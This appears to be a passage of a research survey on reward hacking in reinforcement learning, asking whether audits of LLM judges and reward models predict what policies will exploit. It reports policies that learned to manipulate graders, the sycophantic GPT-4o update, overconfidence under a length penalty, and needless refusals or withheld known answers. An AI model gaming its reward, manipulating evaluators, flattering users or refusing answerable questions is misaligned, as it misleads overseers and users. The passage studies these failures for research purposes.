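The exploits were ordinary-looking wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. Wang classified 220 accepted solutions that were wrong according to the gold label. Of these, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. An audit using worthless strings such as "Thought process:" would not have measured how often the judges accept wrong solutions like these.

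### Was the judge to blame?

None of the 12 pairs improved accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points on average. Accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, it dropped from 33% to 2%, while the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%.

Where accuracy stayed flat, the training recipe could have been the cause, so Wang repeated it with the gold label as the reward, using two seeds for each policy. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the main runs can be attributed to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain, so its flat accuracy in the main runs is not evidence against a judge.

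### How far and how soon

Judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between AUC and onset was 0.51, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.92, so the audit did not clearly predict how soon exploitation would begin.

The result for depth is also fragile. It relies heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, which had the highest AUC and by far the shallowest exploitation with both policies. Without its two pairs, the correlation calculated from the table is only −0.45. Wang's interval is also too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent even though they share judges and policies.

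Judges with nearly the same AUC could also differ widely in depth. With the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of 0.844 and 0.842 but depths of 0.82 and 0.67. Even the best judge's false-positive rate rose from roughly 20% at the start to about 50% by the end. AUC helped to rank these judges, but a high AUC did not mean a judge was safe to train against.

The evidence that AUC predicts exploitation better than the capability gap does is suggestive but inconclusive. Before training against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which, if the gap were a good predictor, the pair with the larger gap should have resisted exploitation at least as long as the other. In both, it was exploited sooner, by a factor of 2.6 in the first. Across all 12 pairs, however, Wang could not establish that AUC was the better predictor of either the depth or the onset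 of exploitation.

Preregistration did not guarantee a good analysis. The main threshold for the onset of exploitation was originally 0.5, just above the level at which exploitation of the Qwen2.5-7B judge levelled off. Three of the four runs with the smaller policy never reached that threshold, so under the registered rule the larger policy appeared to exploit this judge much sooner. With a threshold of 0.3, the difference nearly disappeared. Wang reported the registered verdict but did not adopt it.

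### A blind test of eight predictors

Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC, using eight pairs whose training results were already known (four judges, each paired with both policies). Wang compared eight new candidates with three baselines: AUC, the starting false-positive rate, and a risk score from Zhou that multiplies that rate by the policy's error rate.

Wang used a written selection rule to choose the *calibration slope*, which measures how steeply the chance that a solution is correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for Zhou's risk score and 0.76 for AUC. Wang recorded a cryptographic hash of the choice and the fitted forecast so that any later change would be detectable. Wang then tested the forecast on three new judges, Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models, with four runs per judge using the smaller policy.

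The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three. The slope's forecasts of depth were off by 0.19 on average, and AUC's by 0.10. The slope's large advantage on the known judges did not carry over to these three, but this doesn't establish that AUC is the better predictor, because a random ordering of three judges is correct one time in six.

Choosing a predictor after the fact makes such disappointments likely. The eight known pairs involved only four judges. A worthless predictor has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four judges correctly, and the chance that at least one of eight independent worthless predictors does so is 29%. The highest correlation among the candidates is therefore biased upwards, because it partly reflects luck. Wang also defined the candidates after the outcomes were known.

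The slope's lead over AUC was narrower than the two correlations suggest. AUC had also ordered the four known judges correctly within each policy, and it did worse than the slope only when Wang pooled the results from both policies. The blind test used one policy, so it could not check this advantage, which was the only reason for choosing the slope over AUC. The slope also depends mainly on how widely a judge's raw scores are spread. A wider spread should have meant shallower exploitation, but among the new judges, OLMo-2-7B had a wider spread than Llama-3.1-8B and was exploited more deeply.

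### Why errors spread in one study and not the other

Zhang's policies kept making the same errors at the same rate, while Wang's learned to make errors that their judges accepted more often. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on whether a judge accepts the same wrong answer on many prompts or only a few. They tested this with a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. They varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer.

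Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. The results differ because all problems use the same network. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others, and training on problems where the verifier rejects that answer makes it less likely again. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

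Two repairs to a verifier can look equally good in an audit but affect the trained policy differently. In one experiment, the researchers removed either a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem or the same number of scattered errors. Removing the shared error left the policy 8 points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

Zhang's leaks are specific to each task, whereas the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues studied works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why exploitation of the leaks stayed flat while the other cheating grew, but they have not tested the idea on real language models. It would also fit Wang's results, since a confident, fluent style can make wrong solutions more acceptable on any problem. Wang's judges also gave graded scores, so more plausible wrong solutions scored higher,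 whereas Zhang's test suites gave every passing program the same reward.

### Samples from the policy, and small experiments

Zhang and Wang both audited their judges on responses from the policy they were about to train, and Lyu and colleagues sampled their starting policies to measure propensity. Errors appear in such samples roughly as often as they will at the start of training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly GRPO would reinforce cheating responses sampled at the start. In 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of 16 preregistered ones, this measure correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating.

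Neither Zhang nor Wang compared an audit on the policy's own samples with an audit on other responses, so the studies do not prove that those samples were necessary. A task's leakiness for one of Zhang's models correlated at about 0.7 with its leakiness for another, which suggests that samples from a similar model would have been a fair substitute.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had some success with an audit that itself used no policy samples. They trained models to explain access-control decisions, where a program can calculate exactly which reasons are correct. Their audit used written explanations, some padded with irrelevant reasons, to measure how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations and whether the judge scored too generously on average. Combined with a short pilot run, these measures indicated what kind of failure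 to expect. One generous judge did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and the policy trained against it learned to list more of them.

The researchers predicted in advance that training with that judge would also reduce true quality in replications with other software and models, and it did in all ten runs. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments, and none of the possible causes they tested accounted for the difference. The audit set could reveal padding because the researchers had included padded explanations in it. Knowing what to include is much easier when the researchers have designed the judge's flaws themselves.

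All these experiments were small. The largest policy that Zhang, Wang or Lyu and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and Arunkumar and colleagues' policies had about 4 billion. No run lasted more than 800 steps, and the tasks were short, with gold labels that a program could compute. The audits were also small. Zhang's contained 4,000 programs for the training tasks, and Wang's contained about 2,000 solutions from each policy. Samples of that size could easily miss rare exploits like those that Huang and colleagues' policy eventually found.

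## Exploits that audits did not contain

A larger sample makes a rare exploit easier to catch, but only if someone measures the feature that changes. In several documented cases, nobody measured it until after training.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

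$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\, \frac{n}{100}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of $\lambda$.

After 600 steps, they tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

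| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest penalty, the policy answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right (lower AUROC). A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused none of them, so the reward model alone was not responsible.

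Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as bias substitution. They attribute it to reward models favouring confident answers and to a length penalty removing the words a policy would use to express doubt. The evidence is stronger for a loss of accuracy than for a shift towards confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of them. The size of that fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the final accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers also didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence more strongly in the trained policies' responses, or whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often.

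Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, so a well-informed developer could have known about the bias. But all twelve runs used the same reward model, and stated confidence rose significantly only with the strongest penalty. To forecast the rise, the developer would have had to predict how the penalty would interact with the bias, which can't be inferred from the size of the bias.

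According to Lamparth and colleagues, another group used the same kind of penalty with PPO and saw a different side effect, in which the remaining exploitation took the form of overcautious refusals. The group showed this with examples but didn't measure refusals against a policy trained without the penalty.

### Length corrections that pass their own test

An audit can measure the right feature but make the wrong comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction called post-hoc calibration on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. The method uses responses to many prompts to fit a smooth curve of reward against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores.

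On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction almost eliminated the bias it was designed to remove. Averaged over the five reward models, the absolute correlation between reward and length in the pooled responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection never compares responses to different prompts. The researchers therefore had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt, measured the correlation among those 64, and let each reward model select the best one:

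| Reward model | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts (before, after) | Win rate against uncorrected selection | Correlation within GSM8K prompts (before, after) | GSM8K accuracy (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297, 0.015 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030, 0.146 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022, 0.112 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
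| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005, 0.134 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024, 0.074 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

After the correction, all three Skywork models went from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and the AllenAI model's preference for shorter responses grew. On GSM8K, the four newer models had almost no length bias before the correction and favoured longer responses after it. Only DeBERTa, the oldest model, became less biased on both benchmarks.

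The practical effects were mostly small. Every win rate was within 2 points of 50%, and the only large accuracy loss was the AllenAI model's 3.6-point drop on GSM8K. The size of the remaining bias didn't predict the harm. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest reversal on AlpacaEval, yet the responses it selected there improved slightly. Measuring length bias within prompts would have exposed the failed corrections, but it would not have identified the reward models whose selections got worse.

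Results for a second correction support the same conclusion. This method, developed by Fein and colleagues, deletes the direction for length from a reward model's activations. It moved the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero for all five models. For four of them, responses selected with the correction won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons against responses selected without it. For the AllenAI model, the correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate was 46.2%, the worst result for either method. The researchers didn't measure other features of the selected responses, so they can't say whether the correction exposed another bias or removed useful information. The win rate also depends partly on response length despite being adjusted for it, so some of the apparent loss may come from the benchmark.

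### What 30 studies of bias correction measured

Researchers who correct one bias rarely check for others. Lamparth and colleagues' survey covers 30 works. Twelve of them reported an improved policy without ruling out that another bias had replaced the corrected one, and only three of those twelve are listed as measuring any possible side effect. All three measured response length, and one also measured refusals. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence.

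The work that measured refusals introduced CROME, a method that trains a reward model on extra examples designed to separate causes of quality from irrelevant features. With best-of-N selection, CROME's reward model chose refusals of harmless requests slightly more often than the uncorrected one, by 0.1 to 0.7 points at every N tested.

In one of the five surveyed works where true reward fell, the researchers had balanced their preference data so that length no longer indicated which answer annotators preferred. On one dataset, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another group applied the same procedure to the same dataset and measured a drop of only 3.2 points. Accuracy may fall because longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model that ignores length loses some information about quality.

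The survey mostly documents missing evidence, and some of the corrections it could not confirm may have worked. Its standard is also strict, since a correction is not a clean success if any other irrelevant feature shifts, even if the policy improves overall. For two of the five works, the evidence of a fall comes from the best-of-N tests described above, where most differences were small.

### Exploits that also fooled the gold label

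Gold labels can't reveal an exploit that produces errors in both the labels and the judge's verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this happened.

The gold label was a grade from 0 to 9 assigned by gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight language model. The judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to reproduce these grades. Some judges output a grade immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning, but two were trained only with reinforcement learning.

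For the static audit, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 responses from other models. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. They then trained policies against the judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold label | Did policies reach high gold scores by the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
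| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.893 | Yes |

Agreement predicted these outcomes poorly. Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge exploited it, while policies trained with a judge that had much lower agreement scored well on the gold label. The two 4B judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results.

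Liu and colleagues read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B judge with imitation of the gold model's reasoning, and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that manipulates graders, and all of the more than 100 responses they inspected used the same strategy. The gold scores had risen, making imitation look like a successful defence, because gpt-oss-120b also overrated this text.

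The exploit worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. This put an 8-billion-parameter policy ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. A policy trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses did similarly well on creative writing and nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the exploits don't always transfer this well.

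The 738 audit responses came from the same source as the judges' training data, a collection of ordinary answers from other models. However, the researchers had seen this general kind of manipulation in preliminary runs and had written rules against it into the grading prompt. After the main runs, they revised the gold model's prompt several times to target the specific strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

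Imitation may have helped the exploit transfer. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also acquire its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the judge can exploit the gold model too. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and it can't account for GPT-4.1's errors, since no judge imitated GPT-4.1.

A study that relies on a language model for its gold label can record a badly exploited judge as safe, and so count an audit's wrong forecast as correct. Liu and colleagues found the problem only by reading the responses.

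### Policies that inherit a judge's doubts

A judge can also harm a policy by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, given the question but no reference answer.

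With a threshold of 50%, the main judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In some runs, the stricter judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capitals of 187 former states in a set of test questions, including Rome for the Roman Empire. After 120 training steps with a strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. None of the test questions had appeared in training. The 750 training questions included only twelve about former states whose capitals Llama could already name, and the judge had rejected its correct answer to eleven of them.

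When the researchers prevented the policy from writing "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had declined to answer. It had learned to withhold correct answers because "I don't know" received a higher reward than an answer the judge would reject.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced another strict judge with a fixed record of its verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the twelve known capitals. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals in the test. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected.

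The policies also amplified differences in the judges' rejection rates. A judge built on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained against it refused to answer 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states. The judge's rejection rates roughly predicted the policy's refusals for former states but greatly overestimated them for present-day states.

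The problem did not show up in accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know." Yue and Vance compared these policies with others that were trained on random rejections and said "I don't know" equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies withheld 25.5 answers they had known, and the comparison policies withheld 26.6. But the judge-trained policies concentrated their refusals on certain kinds of question.

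Milder settings reduced the damage with some judges. When the judges accepted as many answers as an answer key would, two of the four still led Llama to refuse about 40% of the former-state capital questions, while the other two led it to refuse 3% and 7%.

A panel of judges did not help, because the judges mostly shared the same error. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases, although the judges came from different developers. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

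Errors about individual answers, by contrast, hardly spread to new questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. This fits Li, Pandey and Chen's proposal that errors spread when many prompts share them.

Yue and Vance studied only short factual questions, and both categories they found policies giving up came from the same dataset. One experiment tried a different task, in which the policy had to decide which requests to refuse, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so it could not show whether such doubts spread there too.

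### Two accounts from OpenAI

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and a small trial with real users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

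No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but had not made that work part of its release checks. These checks used the updated model's own responses, so the gap was a missing test, not the use of another model's responses. A developer can test the trained policy and still miss a change in a behaviour that no test measures.

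The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. If that is right, auditing each reward signal separately would also have been inadequate, because the outcome depended on how the signals combined.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case with better evidence about its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

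OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with the words higher. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the words spread at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. OpenAI suspects that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit.

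This comparison is effectively a bias audit, and OpenAI could have run it early in training if anyone had thought to test the word "goblin". Testing every word would produce many false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an audit of 10,000 words that had no effect on the reward would flag about 100 of them. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for other words, so its account doesn't show whether "goblin" would have stood out before it began to spread.

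Company accounts like these can't show how often audits fail, because they describe problems that people had already noticed. Users' complaints prompted the first investigation of ChatGPT's verbal habits. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that the explanation of the goblins followed press coverage and public speculation. Such accounts would omit biased rewards that had no visible effect and exploits that nobody noticed.

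The GPT-4o and goblin cases provide weaker evidence about causes than an experiment does. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI traced the goblin words to a particular reward but did not report a training run without that reward. Neither account describes a static audit of the rewards before training, so the cases show what OpenAI failed to measure and are not examples of a completed audit whose prediction was wrong.

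### How far wider audits can go

Developers can add each missed exploit to the next audit. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. This is worth doing because a test for a known problem can be reused on every later model, and the same flaws recur across judges.

Yue and Vance provide the best evidence that a wider audit can also make useful forecasts. They recommend collecting the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, scoring them with the judge, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. For questions about the capitals of former states, trained policies refused at most 12% of the category when their judge had rejected no more than two of the twelve known answers, and between 28% and 98% when it had rejected seven or more.

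The method also pointed to a second category, questions asking which country something is in. In training, judges rejected 62% of the correct answers that Llama consistently gave to these questions. In a later test on 2,569 new questions of many kinds, Llama policies trained with the judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had reliably answered, compared with 42% for policies trained on equally strict random rejections.

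This audit has advantages that many others lack. It uses the policy's own answers, which can be sorted naturally by the wording of the questions. The answers are also only a few words long, so there is little need to account for changes in the policy's style. An open-ended response has many more features that could change, and an auditor has to decide which to count.

Automated searches can suggest features that people would overlook. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in their length experiment, that tested 17 candidate features. The reward model favoured ten that a strong language model judged to make responses worse, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The audit did not measure expressed confidence, so a developer relying on even this broad search would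 not have anticipated the overconfidence that followed the length penalty. The auditors caution that a policy may never learn a bias they found in the reward model.

Adding confidence to the list would have only partly closed that gap, because the same bias against hedging had different effects with and without the penalty. Theorem 3.9 also holds no matter how many features an auditor measures on a fixed audit set. Auditing more features gives a developer more possible problems to watch for during training but does not show which of them the policy will develop.

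Combinations of features are even harder to cover. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a judge may overrate a combination whose parts look harmless on their own. The exploits that Liu and colleagues found combined several tactics, and rules written in advance against that kind of manipulation did not stop them.

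## Best-of-N selection and short training runs as tests of a judge

A developer can optimize a little against the judge and see which features become more common in the outputs, rather than trying to list every feature a policy might exploit. This *probe run* can be either a short period of reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend such tests to researchers who claim to have corrected a bias in a judge. A developer can use the same tests to forecast what a policy would exploit in a full training run.

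### The procedure

The developer first chooses a starting policy, ideally the one they plan to train, because the same judge can affect different policies in different ways (Theorem 3.9). They then either apply best-of-N selection to the policy's responses or train it with GRPO or PPO, using the planned settings but stopping early.

They then compare the optimized responses with the policy's original ones, using a gold label and several features. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, since changing one can change another. They studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, although sycophancy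 did not change significantly in their GRPO experiment.

The developer tests a correction to the judge by running the whole comparison twice, once with the original judge and once with the corrected one.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a second starting policy of a different lineage, such as one built on another pretrained model. If a feature grows in both, the judge is probably the main cause, but if it grows in only one, the forecast may not apply to other policies. A clean result means only that none of the measured features shifted. Developers can catch some shifts in unmeasured features by reading the optimized responses, which is how Liu and colleagues found that their policy had learned to manipulate graders.

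### How far best-of-N can reach

A larger N moves the selected responses further from the starting policy's usual ones. To calculate how far, give each response a rank $u$, the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score below it. Selecting the best of $N$ makes a response of rank $u$ more probable by a factor of $N u^{N-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses is the KL divergence:

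$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula assumes that scores rarely tie. The distance grows slowly with N, since each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses. Best-of-N can also raise a rare response's share at most N-fold, because the judge can pick that response only if it is among the N samples.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible share for a response the policy writes once in a million times |
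|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.0016% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 7.3 | 0.4% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6% |
| 2 million | 13.5 | 86% |

Wang measured how far policies had moved when exploitation began. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against Qwen2.5-3B had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats, which best-of-N matches with an N of 400 to 4,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against Qwen2.5-7B had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats, which requires an N of 2 million to 20 million, far too many responses per prompt for a routine test. Only two of the four runs for that pair have this measurement.

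These equivalents probably overstate what best-of-N needs, because reinforcement learning also changes a policy in ways unrelated to the judge's errors. In the runs that Wang checked, sampling became concentrated on the answers each policy already gave when always choosing the most probable next token. This concentration, which also occurred when the gold label was the reward, adds to the KL divergence without exploiting anything.

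Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same amount of optimization or exploitation. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods. The relationship between the judge's score and true quality was more similar across methods, so it is safer to compare policies at equal judge scores than at equal KL.

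Best-of-N shifts the distribution of responses much less when the judge is a yes-or-no verifier, because all accepted responses tie and selection picks among them at random. If the verifier accepts 22% of the responses to a prompt, the KL divergence cannot exceed about 1.5 nats, however large N is. A worthless pattern that makes up 0.3% of responses, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the time, would make up about 1.2% of the selected responses. A developer can calculate that figure from the propensity, the FPR and the overall acceptance rate, without running best-of-N. Training can go further because each update changes which responses the verifier scores next, so a short training run is the more informative test for these judges.

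### Overoptimization curves

The experiments by Gao and colleagues are also the source of the *overoptimization curve*, a plot of true quality against the amount of optimization. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold label, and the judges were smaller reward models trained on its preferences. As optimization increased, the gold score typically rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

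$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the initial improvement faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

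The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. This is good evidence that results from moderate selection can be used to predict the effect of much heavier selection. They can't be used in the same way to predict the effect of reinforcement learning, which has a different formula and coefficients.

Later work has extended the curves in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the judge. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons and optimization may use a KL divergence of up to $K$, the achievable gain in true quality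 is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

More optimization therefore stops helping at a distance that depends on the judge's training data, and extra data extends that distance slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. But they optimized by best-of-N or by reweighting the starting policy's responses, so the fit doesn't show whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

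A smooth curve can forecast the total loss from many small errors, but it is poor at predicting a rare exploit. Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their tuned verifier only after about 450 steps, so a curve fitted to the first 400 would not have predicted the exploit. The curves also describe overall quality, so they can't show which flaw caused a decline.

### Score inflation without training

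Zhou optimized against judges that had no reference answer, both with and without training. In the self-play experiments, the same Qwen3 model wrote and judged answers to GSM8K problems, and DPO then made the accepted answers more likely. In this setup, acceptance rose to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The room for such inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy and FNR is the share of correct answers the judge rejects, then

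$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

With a starting accuracy of 21%, the gap can reach at most 79 points, and in Zhou's experiment it reached 74. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the acceptance rate did not rise above its accuracy.

For the test without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests determined which programs worked. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. After best-of-16 selection, the gap was 59 points. Zhou found a similar inflation on 30 competition mathematics problems, where Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers and the gap after best-of-16 selection was 35 points.

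Part of this growth is automatic. The judge accepted nearly half of the individual programs, so it will usually accept at least one of 16, whether or not its errors are exploitable. A more informative result is that selecting the programs the judge rated highest raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%.

Zhou trained on arithmetic problems but used best-of-N on code and competition mathematics, so these experiments don't test whether best-of-N results predict what training would do to the same policy. Studies of reward model benchmarks come closer to testing this, but their results conflict. Kim and colleagues found that best-of-N results predicted PPO results well. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, however, a developer who relied on best-of-N alone could have chosen a reward model that was poorly suited to the policy and improved it little with PPO.

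### Early steps and small policies as forecasts

Wang's results allow a rough test of short training runs, although Wang did not design the study as one. Exploitation typically began between steps 13 and 49, and Wang measured its depth over steps 101 to 150. Across the 12 pairs of policy and judge, exploitation that began earlier also went deeper, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in magnitude. The static audit's AUC correlated less strongly with depth, at 0.69. Without the two pairs that used Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations are 0.81 for onset and 0.45 for AUC.

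The comparison favors the early steps because onset and depth come from the same training runs, so a chance event in a run can affect both. A separate probe run would probably predict somewhat less well. Even so, the first 50 steps seem to contain information about these judges that the audit missed.

The same data suggest that a smaller policy can stand in for a larger one. When Wang trained the 0.5-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter policies against four of the judges, the order of the judges was the same for both policies, by onset and by depth. Two random orders of four judges would match one time in 24. Exact timing was less consistent. Against Llama-3.2-3B, typical onset was at step 19 for the smaller policy and step 34 for the larger one. The comparison is also limited to two policies from the Qwen2.5 family that differ only threefold in size.

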